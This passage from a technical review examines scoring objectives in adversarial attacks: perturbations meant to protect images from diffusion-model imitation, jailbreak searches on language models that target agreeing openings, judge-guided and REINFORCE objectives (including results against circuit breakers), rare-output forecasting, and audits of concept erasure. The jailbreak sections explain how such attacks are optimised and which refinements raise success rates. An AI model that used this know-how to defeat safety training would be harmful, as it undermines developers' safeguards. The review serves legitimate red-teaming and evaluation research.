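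If the encoder is the weak part, a model without one should be harder to attack. Xue and Chen (2024) tested this in *Pixel is a Barrier* using pixel-space models, which add noise to the picture itself rather than to a latent. They ran the same loss-raising attack on latent and pixel-space models, with changes of up to 16/255. The FID of edits rose by 181 for two versions of Stable Diffusion, by 89 for another latent model, and by only 1 or 2 for three pixel-space models.

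A rough calculation suggests why. On a colour scale from −1 to 1, a change of 16/255 of the range is about 0.125. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, this shrinks to 0.12 at level 100 and 0.035 at level 500, where the added noise has standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.96. The denoiser has learned to remove much larger disturbances, though a deliberately designed pattern can do more harm than random noise of the same size.

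Xue and Chen report the quality of the edits but not how far the loss rose, so their comparison doesn't show why the attack failed to spoil the pixel-space models' edits. The attack may not have raised the loss, or it may have raised the loss without harming the edits. One of the three models also had an easier test, because it enlarges a small picture that Xue and Chen left unprotected.

Owners often can't check any of this on the model they want to guard against. *MIRAGE* (2026) points out that the most powerful image editors are available only through an interface that hides the model, so an outsider can't compute the loss. It instead aims for false moderation, which presumably means getting the service to treat a harmless picture as forbidden. However, Le and colleagues report that their loss-based tool disrupted images from a commercial service whose model they couldn't inspect.

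### After retraining and processing

Le and colleagues' results show how protection can fail while the loss on the protected photographs stays the same, since the loss computed on one protected photograph doesn't depend on which other photographs the imitator has. They trained DreamBooth on four photographs of a person and varied how many were protected. With all four protected, the face-recognition score was 0.33. It rose to 0.43 with one unprotected photograph, 0.53 with two and 0.61 with three, close to the 0.63 without any protection.

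Ordinary image processing before training had a similar effect. In one case the face-recognition score returned to 0.59, and the share of images without a detectable face fell from 63% to 7%, the same as without protection. But BRISQUE, a general measure of image quality on which higher is worse, was 40.7, compared with 36.4 with intact protection and 15.6 with none. Le and colleagues cite the high BRISQUE values as evidence that their defence is reasonably robust. That seems too generous, because the defence is meant to stop people from making recognisable images of someone, and the images were recognisable again. The processing itself may have caused the poor quality score.

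Liang and Wu, who led the work on AdvDM, wrote in *Mist* the same year (2023) that existing protections transferred poorly between methods of imitation and were weak against simple countermeasures. Their new tool, also called Mist, combines the denoising loss with an attack on the encoder, and they report better results on both.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, ran a larger test with human judges. They studied Anti-DreamBooth, Mist, and Glaze, a popular tool that attacks the encoder. For each of ten artists, they retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, using countermeasures an imitator could assemble from existing software, and generated images for ten prompts. Five annotators compared each image with one from a model trained on the artist's *unprotected* work, judging quality and style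 separately, and Hönig and colleagues averaged the two results. Annotators would prefer the image from protected art 50% of the time if protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

With the best single countermeasure, the median across artists was above 40% for each of the three tools. That is somewhat below 50%, so the tools may still have provided a little protection. When Hönig and colleagues picked the best of four countermeasures for each image, the result always beat the unprotected baseline, but the baseline had only one attempt.

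Glaze was weak even against an imitator who made no effort to defeat it. Annotators preferred about 30% of the images from models trained on Glaze-protected art to those from models trained on unprotected art, whereas Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the training set-up, mainly the software library, the model and the settings.

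The protection tools may have done little even for the artists who seemed well protected. Countermeasures against the tools were least successful for artists whose style the model imitated poorly even from unprotected pictures, so a failed imitation of their work is weak evidence that the protection worked.

Glaze's makers had dismissed an earlier attack on their tool because its evaluation relied on automated metrics and it did poorly on contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues used human judges and included work by five contemporary artists, for whom the best countermeasure succeeded 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.2% for historical artists. The judges were paid online workers, however, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part.

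After Hönig and colleagues shared their findings, Glaze's makers released version 2.1. Hönig and colleagues say it protects against the specific attacks in their study, but that it can't help pictures already online with the older protection and that imitators can adapt again. An owner has to choose the changes before posting a picture, and an imitator can then wait and try several methods on it.

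### Predicting the result for one picture

Raising the loss on one model beforehand therefore doesn't necessarily predict the quality of images made after retraining, processing or a change of model. The loss could still help to show which pictures are better protected. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*. They applied six protection methods at nine strengths to 300 artworks, then retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one artwork at a time. Their protection score is 0 if the imitation is as good as one made from the unprotected artwork, and 1 if it is no better than what the model produces without retraining. They computed the score with two measures of style similarity, CSD and ArtSim, and tried to predict it before any retraining.

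| Information used for the prediction | Typical error (CSD) | Typical error (ArtSim) |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the method and strength | 0.213 | 0.241 |
| Features of the original artwork | 0.186 | 0.212 |
| The above, plus a record of the protection run | 0.181 | 0.202 |
| The above, plus models' responses to the protected picture | 0.166 | 0.198 |
| One actual retraining run | 0.153 | 0.189 |

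The record of the protection run includes the loss curve, the gradients, and the size and location of the changes. Together, these reduced the error by only 0.005 for CSD and 0.010 for ArtSim. The loss may still be useful, since the artwork's features may already hold some of the same information, and several of the six methods don't try to raise the denoising loss. But an owner who watched the loss rise would learn little about the outcome beyond what they could learn from the artwork itself. One of the most useful signals came from having a model edit the protected picture and examining the result.

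Some artworks are much harder to protect than others. Kang and colleagues had five raters set a threshold at which about half of the imitations had lost the style or were too distorted to use. When they used the same method and strength for every artwork and limited how visible the changes could be on average, 17.8% of artworks fell below that threshold on CSD. Among the quarter that were hardest to protect, 48.4% did.

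## Scoring language-model attacks by the probability of a chosen reply

Testers who attack a language model usually want to know whether they can get it to answer a request that it ought to refuse. That depends on the whole reply, which may run to hundreds of words, but most automated searches score only how the reply begins. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, set the pattern. The tester writes an agreeing opening in advance, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The search then looks for a prompt $x$ that lowers the token loss of this opening:

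$$\min_x\; -\log p(y_{\text{open}} \mid x)$$

The opening stays the same throughout, like the reference image in ReLAPSe, and only the prompt changes.

### An opening in place of a reply

A model that has started its reply by agreeing is more likely to go on to help, so an attack can be scored by the model's loss on an agreeing opening. Computing this loss takes one run of the network, without generating text or using a judge. The loss is also differentiable, so its gradient can help identify which words of the prompt to replace.

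Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, set out what the alternative would cost. The tester's real aim is to raise the combined probability of every harmful reply,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{H}} p(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of replies that a judge would count as harmful. This set is far too large to add up. A tester could estimate the sum by sampling, but would then have to generate and judge many long replies for every candidate prompt.

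The price of the shortcut is that the score ignores everything after the opening. Let $p$ be the probability of the opening, $h$ the share of replies with that opening that turn out harmful, and $k$ the share of harmful replies among those that begin in some other way. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = p\,h + (1-p)\,k$$

and the token loss depends only on $p$. Here are two invented prompts, with $k$ set to zero for simplicity.

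| | Probability of the opening | Token loss | Harmful content after it | Harmful replies overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 | 0.11 | 5% | 0.045 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 | 1.20 | 60% | 0.18 |

The search ranks prompt A above prompt B, although B produces a harmful reply four times as often. Reducing the loss to zero wouldn't help, because it would only make $p$ equal to one, and the result would still depend on $h$.

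*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case like prompt A. An attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model from Google, found a prompt that gave the agreeing opening a probability of more than 60%, but the model completed the reply harmlessly.

### Low loss without success

*Don't Say No* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) ran the standard search for 500 steps and tested 50 candidate prompts every 25 steps. Neither the most successful candidate overall nor the most successful one from the last step had the lowest loss. This is fairly weak evidence that loss is a poor score, because candidates from the same step are similar prompts with similar losses, and which of the 50 succeeds most often is partly luck. The loss could rank prompts well in general and still fail to identify the most successful one.

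Zhou and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from averaging the loss over the opening's tokens, since the average can be low even when the first token is very improbable. But for a fixed opening, dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change how the prompts rank. A better explanation may be that the score measures only the probability of the exact wording. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. Under one prompt, the first token has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.99 each. Under another, all ten have 0.6. The average losses are 0.47 and 0.51, so the search ranks the first prompt higher, although the model would begin with the agreeing word only 1% of the time. Under the second prompt it would do so 60% of the time, and it might then go on to agree in different words. Zhou and colleagues' remedy addresses this by giving more weight to the first few tokens. It also penalizes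 common refusal phrases.

Zhu and colleagues found that attacks can also fail later in the reply. They ran 800 attacks with the standard opening against four models and labelled the replies by hand. As the loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but more replies stopped after agreeing or were unfaithful to the request, for example by treating it as a joke. More than 80% of the attacks failed even when the loss was low. When they inserted the opening into the model's reply themselves, which amounts to a loss of zero, the refusals disappeared but the success rate was not much higher.

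Their later runs, scored by an automatic judge, show how much the failures differ between models. All figures are percentages. In the runs for the last column, the search could add twice as much text to the request, which generally let it reach a lower loss.

| Model | Succeeded | Refused | Incomplete | Unfaithful | Succeeded with more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 26.1 |
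| Llama-3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 | 9.5 |

Lowering the loss helps only while attacks fail because the model won't begin its reply with the chosen opening. The stronger search doubled the success rate on Llama-2, where most attacks had failed because the model refused, but did not improve it on Gemma-2, where refusals were already rare.

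Zhu and colleagues think developers may have trained the newer models to avoid this opening or to recover after it. If so, the score becomes less reliable as more attackers use it.

### Swapping only the score

A tester can find out how much the choice of score matters by changing only the score and keeping the rest of the search the same. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ECHO* with 100 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023. They measured success with the judge from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and with StrongREJECT, which rates how usable the harmful content is on a scale from 0 to 1.

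| Score that guided the search | HarmBench success | Mean StrongREJECT rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 1% | 0.062 |
| Share of the request's main words that appear in the reply | 2% | 0.099 |
| Probability of an agreeing opening | 8% | 0.253 |
| Judge of the full reply | 59% | 0.793 |

Scoring by the opening's probability worked better than using no score, but much worse than using a judge that reads the reply. All four versions took between 74 and 82 seconds per request, so the judge added almost no time.

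The test favours the judge in several ways, however. Before the comparison, Wu and colleagues tuned their own search to get high scores from that judge. They also built the judge for the purpose, by training a small language model on 29,744 replies from earlier attacks that three larger models had rated. Their search doesn't use gradients, so it gives up the main advantage of the opening's loss. Geisler and colleagues got 32% from the standard gradient-guided search on the same model, with the HarmBench requests and judge, so the 8% probably understates what the opening's loss can do. The model is three years old, and when Wu and colleagues tried prompts found on other models against GPT-5.4, a much newer commercial system, the prompts succeeded on only 10% of requests.

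The score also picks the final prompt. The search tries up to 1,000 prompts per request and returns the one that scored highest. A judge that has read 1,000 replies can pick out a lucky success even if it did nothing to guide the search, but the opening's probability is computed without the replies.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that picking the best reply doesn't explain the gap by itself. They changed only the search, keeping the judge and the number of tries the same. A version that sometimes moved to worse prompts on purpose succeeded on 5% of requests, simple hill-climbing on 21%, and the full search on 59%. The judge could pick the best of about 1,000 replies in every case, so it seems to help mostly by guiding a good search. The successes also look real, because human ratings were close to HarmBench's. On 200 replies from two other models, HarmBench counted 71.0%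 as successful, and two people who saw none of the scores counted 70.5% and 72.5%.

### Choosing a better opening

AdvPrefix keeps the opening's loss as the search score but replaces the standard opening with one chosen for each model and request. Zhu and colleagues rate each candidate opening by how probable it is before the search begins, which estimates $p$ in the formula above, and by how often the model continues it into a complete answer to the request, which estimates $h$. To estimate $h$, they start the reply with each opening, let the model finish it 25 times and have a judge read the results.

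Zhu and colleagues combine the two as $\log p + 20 \log h$, where $p$ is the opening's probability at the start. Doubling $h$ therefore makes up for an opening that is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times less probable. If $p$ were going to stay at its starting value, $\log p + \log h$ would be the natural choice. The heavy weight on $h$ makes sense because the search that follows can raise $p$ a great deal but isn't designed to raise $h$.

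With the new openings, success when the search wrote the whole prompt rose from 14% to 80% on Llama-3 and from 7% to 51% on Gemma-2. Extra text had raised success on Llama-3 by less than four points with the standard opening, but it raised success from 54.6% to 69.7% with the new ones. So the loss became a much better guide to whether an attack would succeed when the search used openings that the model tends to follow with a real answer.

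Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to choose the openings and score the attacks, which could have inflated the gains, but they report similar relative improvements with three other judges. Many attacks still failed after the opening. On Gemma-2, between a third and two fifths of the replies were unfaithful even with the new openings.

### Scoring the replies the model writes

Geisler and colleagues drop the fixed target. Their objective is the average rating a judge gives to the replies the model writes. If the judge's ratings are accurate probabilities of harm, this average equals $P(\text{harm} \mid x)$.

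A judge's rating of finished text has no useful gradient with respect to the prompt, because the model picks whole tokens along the way. REINFORCE, an old method from reinforcement learning, gets around this with the identity

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the judge's rating of the reply $y$ and the average runs over replies sampled from the model. The gradient on the right is the gradient of the ordinary token loss with its sign reversed. So the search still adjusts the token loss, but of several replies at once, and it weights each by how harmful the judge found it. Geisler and colleagues also subtract the average rating of the other replies, much as GRPO does. The standard objective is the special case with a single reply, the agreeing opening, and a rating that is always 1.

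The practical version is only an approximation. It uses at most four replies per step, and they aren't a fair sample because they include the standard opening and the most harmful reply found so far. Even so, it raised the standard search's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B and from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B.

In those tests, the same judge guided the search and scored its success, so the improvement might have been specific to that judge. A second set of experiments partly addresses this concern by using a different judge to guide the search. Success rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma 1.1 7B and from 57% to 69% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama 2 7B. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from using the same judge for both tasks.

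The largest effect was on a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Attacks using the standard objective succeeded on 2% of requests, and those using the new one succeeded on 23%. Geisler and colleagues also report 50%, but that figure covers only requests on which they had already beaten the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful replies that model had given. Even the 23% result shows that a tester who used only the standard objective would have badly overrated the defence.

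They also traced one attack on Llama 3 step by step. The loss of the standard opening fell at first, but rose again after the model's most likely reply had become harmful. A tester watching that loss would have thought the attack was becoming less effective just as it began to work.

Geisler and colleagues separated the two uses of a score in the search, suggesting changes to the prompt and choosing among them. The gradient of the opening's loss was still good enough for suggesting changes, provided that the new score was used to choose among them. Even random suggestions beat the standard search by a wide margin when the new score was used for the choice. P4D divides the work similarly for images, using the loss to propose prompts and a comparison of finished pictures to select one.

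### When the output itself is the risk

Sometimes the tester cares about exact words. Suppose a developer worries that a model will reveal a particular password. If the model samples from its unaltered probabilities, $p(y \mid x)$ for the full password is the chance that it gives the password in one reply to that prompt. A tester can calculate this chance with a single run of the network, even if it is one in a million, whereas estimating it by sampling would take several million replies. At that rate, a million independent replies would have about a 63% chance of revealing the password. A simple text comparison can recognise the password, so the tester doesn't need a judge.

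The probability of one complete harmful reply is a lower bound on $P(\text{harm} \mid x)$, which is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful replies. The probability of an agreeing opening gives no such bound, because all of it may come from harmless replies.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a harder problem, in which the prompt varies as well. They give random inputs, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code, to three very small models with one, two and four layers, and try to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular target token. They picked targets with a true frequency between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that random sampling would usually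 never produce the target.

Their best methods use importance sampling. They look for inputs that give the target token a high logit (the number that the model converts into a probability), draw such inputs more often than they would naturally occur, and then correct for having done so:

$$P(\text{hit}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{hit}]\right]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the natural probability of an input, $q(x)$ is its probability under the altered source, and the last factor is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. If one input in a million is naturally a hit and the altered source makes each hit 100,000 times more common, a tenth of the draws will be hits. Each hit counts as 1/100,000, so the average is again one in a million.

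The model's score guides the search here, but an exact rule determines what counts as a hit, and a correction for the altered input source converts the hits into an estimated frequency. A poor score therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as the altered source can still produce every input that leads to a hit.

The alternative is to extrapolate. One of Wu and Hilton's methods fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate how often the target has the highest logit. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. A more elaborate method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, did better but still performed worse than importance sampling.

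Extrapolation can produce an estimate without finding a triggering input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, importance sampling often finds no such input and its estimate falls to zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events. Underestimation is more dangerous in a safety test, so Wu and Hilton penalize it more heavily. Their penalty is $r - \ln r - 1$, where $r$ is the true frequency divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4.

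Before grading each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton also adjusted them with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true frequencies they knew. A tester studying a real rare failure would seldom have known frequencies to fit such a formula to. Wu and Hilton also point out that a developer could filter out a single dangerous token, and that the behaviours people worry about involve long stretches of text or actions in the world.

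### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer outputs. They wanted to use a test of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among tens of thousands. Another model wrote the queries to elicit instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, the researchers computed the probability of a specified output, which gives a usable number even when the tested model would refuse almost every time.

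The forecast extrapolates from how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-16}$ and the top query in 1,000 has $10^{-8}$. The exponent halves when the number of queries increases tenfold. If this continues, the top query in 10,000 will have $10^{-4}$ and the top query in 100,000 will have $10^{-2}$. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failure, yet one of the 100,000 later queries would produce a failure once in every hundred tries. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. They motivate it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples.

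In forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries, the predicted worst case was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The predictions were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries. Ten data points don't constrain a trend very tightly, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

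The probability of a specified output can still be only a proxy for the real concern. A model could give the same dangerous instructions in thousands of different wordings, and the probability of one wording may be a tiny part of the total. Jones and colleagues therefore also use the probability of a single informative keyword, given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it requires a user who can write the start of the model's reply. Their third measure, the share of sampled replies that contain the keyword, is closest to the real concern but again requires generating many replies.

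The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. This may be reasonable for many ordinary users, if the test queries resemble what they type. The assumption fails for an attacker who searches for the worst prompt, because the search can reach prompts that source would almost never produce.

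## Reconstructing images to audit what an erased model retains

An image model generates a picture from a prompt and starting noise, so an attacker can search over both. Suppose the concept of churches has been erased from a model. An auditor with a photograph of a church can use inversion to find noise from which the model would generate that photograph. If the noise resembles the model's usual starting noise, the auditor may conclude that the model still retains the concept.

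### Inverting and regenerating a picture

Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, start from the hypothesis that a properly erased model has no starting noise that is both likely and leads to a good picture of the concept. They use a version of the generator that adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the picture. Each step is

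$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}\;x_t - \gamma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

where $\gamma_t$ is a known number. Inversion solves for $x_t$ given $x_{t-1}$, starting from the picture's latent. The difficulty is that the formula needs the network's prediction at $x_t$, which the program hasn't found yet. Their inversion method, ReNoise, makes a first guess and refines it several times at each of 50 steps. They then run the generator forward from the recovered noise, with the picture's caption as the prompt, and compare the result with the original.

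They measure reconstruction quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With colour values between 0 and 1, this is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error. At 25 dB, the typical error is about 5.6% of the colour range, and at 31 dB about 2.8%.

They also compute the negative log-likelihood of the recovered noise under the standard Gaussian from which the generator normally draws. They do this for a set $E$ of pictures of the erased concept and a set $R$ of ordinary captioned photographs without it, and compare both with genuine random noise, $N$. The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the values in one set would have to move to match those in another. Their main score, the relative distance, is

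$$d = \frac{\text{EMD}(E, N)}{\text{EMD}(R, N)}$$

A value of 1 means that the noise for the erased concept and the noise for ordinary pictures are equally close to random noise. Successful erasure should give a high value.

Rusanovsky and colleagues tested nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though not every combination. Reconstructions averaged at least 25 dB for every combination tested. The largest relative distance, which they consider small, was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD (their appendix gives 2.43). They conclude that the models still retain the concepts. They also audited the original model, which had nothing erased.

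| Concept | PSNR in dB, erased models | PSNR, original model | Relative distance, erased models | Relative distance, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.05–34.32 | 34.21 | 0.54–1.45 | 1.37 |
| Parachute | 32.33–32.50 | 32.47 | 1.77–2.43 | 2.17 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.42–1.03 | 0.52 |
| Garbage truck | 28.93–29.01 | 28.97 | 1.05–1.98 | 1.98 |
| Church | 28.71–28.76 | 28.71 | 1.78–2.17 | 2.06 |
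| Van Gogh's style | 27.27–27.61 | 27.61 | 1.18–1.77 | 1.76 |

Most of the erased models score almost the same as the original. This could mean that erasure left the memory intact, as Rusanovsky and colleagues believe, or that the audit measures something else, which erasure doesn't affect.

Every model reconstructs the tench pictures at a PSNR of 31.41 dB, including models altered by very different methods. This is probably because most of the error comes from the encoder and decoder that convert pictures to latents and back, which all the models share. PSNR differs much more between concepts than between models, and Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute this to texture, since brushstrokes and bricks are harder to reproduce than skin or sky.

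### Reconstruction without knowledge

A network can reconstruct pictures without having learned anything about them. If it always predicts zero noise, the second term in the formula above disappears, so each step forward multiplies the latent by a known number and each step of inversion divides by the same number. This reconstructs the latent perfectly, whatever the picture shows, because the "noise" produced by inversion is just a faint copy of the picture.

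Trained models can also reconstruct kinds of images that were not in their training data, so an accurate reconstruction does not by itself show that a model remembers the subject. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) reports that a diffusion model trained only on a small set of dog faces accurately reconstructed people, churches and astrophysical images. *One Model to Reconstruct Them All* (2020) used a StyleGAN, an older kind of generator that produces a picture in a single pass, and found that one trained on human faces could faithfully reconstruct churches, cats and bedrooms.

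Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that inversion may be too powerful for auditing what an erased model retains. They cut a photograph of a church into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. After they regenerated the picture and put the patches back in order, a classifier's score for "church" had fallen from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but CLIP's measure of how well the picture matched the word had fallen by only 10%. They respond that the audit still gave sensible results. The shuffled picture had a PSNR of only 15 dB, and its noise had a negative log-likelihood of about 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact photograph.

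This shows that inversion has limits, but not whether the audit can distinguish a known concept from an unknown one, which is the main worry. A shuffled photograph has hard edges wherever two patches meet, unlike any natural picture, and the encoder may struggle with it too. A photograph of an unfamiliar object still has ordinary surfaces, shadows and outlines.

A better control would be a model trained in the same way as the original but on data without churches. The original model provides a score for when the concept is fully present, but there is no score for when it is absent. If the control reconstructed churches as well as the erased models do, from noise that looked just as likely, the audit would give no evidence about what the erased models remember. If it did clearly worse, the close match between the erased models and the original would be good evidence that erasure had failed.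 Training such a control from scratch takes a lot of compute for a model the size of Stable Diffusion, but an auditor could run the comparison on smaller models first.

Rusanovsky and colleagues define memory as the ability to generate the concept, whether the ability comes from training or generalisation. A model that could draw churches without having seen any would count as remembering them. But their definition also requires the generation to have a "reasonable likelihood", so the argument depends on how they measure the likelihood of the noise.

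### A likelihood that depends only on length

For a vector $z$ of $k$ numbers, the negative log-likelihood under a standard Gaussian is

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The first term is a constant, so the score depends only on the length of the vector, $\lVert z\rVert$. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has $k = 16{,}384$, so random noise has an expected score of $\frac{k}{2}(\log 2\pi + 1)$, or about 23,248 nats, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/2}$, or about 91. Nearly all random vectors have a length close to 128.

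A vector in which every number is 1 has a length of exactly 128 and a score of 23,248, so it is ordinary by this measure. Yet random sampling would practically never produce anything like it, because the average of 16,384 random values has a standard deviation of 1/128, which puts an average of 1 at 128 standard deviations from the expected value. A church's latent, rescaled to length 128, would get the same score.

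Rusanovsky and colleagues are aware of part of this problem. They report that the all-zeros vector, which has the highest likelihood, generates poor images. They also generated images of cats from one noise vector scaled to different lengths and found that quality depended on the length. They therefore measure how far a score is from that of random noise, rather than treating a higher likelihood as better. But this only checks whether the noise has a typical length, and it could still be atypical in other ways.

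Recovered noise is often not purely random. *There and Back Again* (2024) examined six diffusion models and found that noise recovered by DDIM inversion, the basic inversion method, was much more correlated from pixel to pixel than random noise and showed traces of the picture. *How I Warped Your Noise* (2025) found that for video frames unlike the training data, the recovered noise was far from Gaussian and contained the frames' spatial layout. In such cases, some of what looks like the model's memory comes from the noise. ReNoise is a more careful method, so its noise may be closer to random.

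Another experiment by Rusanovsky and colleagues suggests that the recovered noise still has some structure. They looked for several different noise vectors that would produce the same picture. Starting from each of ten unrelated photographs, they found a latent that decodes to the target picture, such as a church, and then inverted the ten latents. The resulting vectors had an average cosine distance of 0.58 for one Van Gogh picture and 0.69 for one picture of a tench. Independent random vectors of this size would have a cosine distance within about 0.02 of 1, so the recovered vectors have a lot in common, quite possibly the picture itself, although Rusanovsky and colleagues emphasise how far apart they are. In this experiment the relative distance rose as high as 6.57, for Van Gogh's style on ESD, compared with 4.89 on the original model.

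A network that has learned nothing about pictures can pass both the reconstruction test and the length test. Suppose it treats every latent as random noise with a variance of one. Its best prediction of the added noise is then $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$, and if the steps are small, the generator leaves the latent almost unchanged. The noise recovered for a church is therefore roughly the church's own latent. If that latent has a variance of about one, the noise has a typical length, and the reconstruction is nearly perfect. Passing both parts of the audit therefore doesn't establish that a model can still draw the erased concept. No real erased model works like this network, and the prompt searches described earlier prove that many of them can still draw the concept.

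The length also depends on the kind of picture. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) found that noise recovered from natural images had close to the right variance, while noise recovered from sketches had much lower variance. The original model's relative distances also suggest this, since they ranged from 0.52 for tench to 2.17 for parachutes even though neither concept had been erased from it.

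The relative distance is also hard to interpret, partly because its units are unclear. For nudity on ESD, Rusanovsky and colleagues report that the concept's pictures are 281,700 from random noise, while ordinary pictures are 194,900 from random noise and 15,600 from the concept's pictures. These can't be unsquared distances, because the distance from the concept's pictures to random noise is greater than the sum of the other two. They could be squared distances, which would fit the published figures. If they are, a relative distance of 2.49 means that the concept's noise is only about 1.6 times as far from random noise. Even on the original model, the noise for ordinary photographs would be about 450 nats away, or five times the standard deviation of random noise. "Likely" would then mean only "about as unusual as the noise recovered from other photographs".

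The other is that the ratio can fall because ordinary pictures have moved farther from random noise. On the model that had nudity erased with EraseDiff, the ratio is 0.54, compared with 1.37 on the original. The concept's distance from random noise rose more than fivefold, but the distance for ordinary pictures rose nearly fourteenfold. Rusanovsky and colleagues suggest that ratios below 1 mean the concept was not really forgotten, but general damage is the more likely cause here. In *Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues, 2025), a nudity-erased EraseDiff model's pictures for everyday captions had an FID of 233, compared with 17 for the original.

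### Steering away from a concept or removing it

Inversion is one of several ways to look for what an erased model retains. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two reasons a model asked for a dog may draw something else. In guidance-based avoidance, the model has learned to steer away from dogs when the prompt mentions them, but it can still draw one. In destruction-based removal, the erasure has made pictures of dogs improbable whatever the input. The output doesn't show which has happened, since a model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters.

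They tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three artistic styles, using several probes:

- Textual inversion learns a new "word" from 100 pictures of the concept.
- UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt.
- In completion, the original model carries out the first 5 or 10 of 50 generation steps and the erased model does the rest.
- The noise probe adds extra noise at every step, generates 24 pictures per prompt with different settings, and keeps the one that best matches the concept according to CLIP.

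The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised as the erased concept. In the last row, a high figure is good.

| Probe | Gradient ascent | Task vector | STEREO | RECE | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept's name | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Textual inversion | 0.6 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 58.2 | 31.8 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 6.5 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 16.6 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
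| Completion after 5 steps | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 36.5 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 3.2 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
| Extra noise | 2.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 13.0 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
| Unrelated concepts | 52.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 71.3 | 75.0 |

When the prompt is the concept's name, all seven methods look successful. UCE and the two versions of ESD do badly on all the other probes, which is consistent with avoiding the concept rather than removing it. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting pictures of the concept, does well on all of them and seems closest to removal. Models erased this way also draw unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time, but this general damage is too small to explain why they almost never draw the erased ones.

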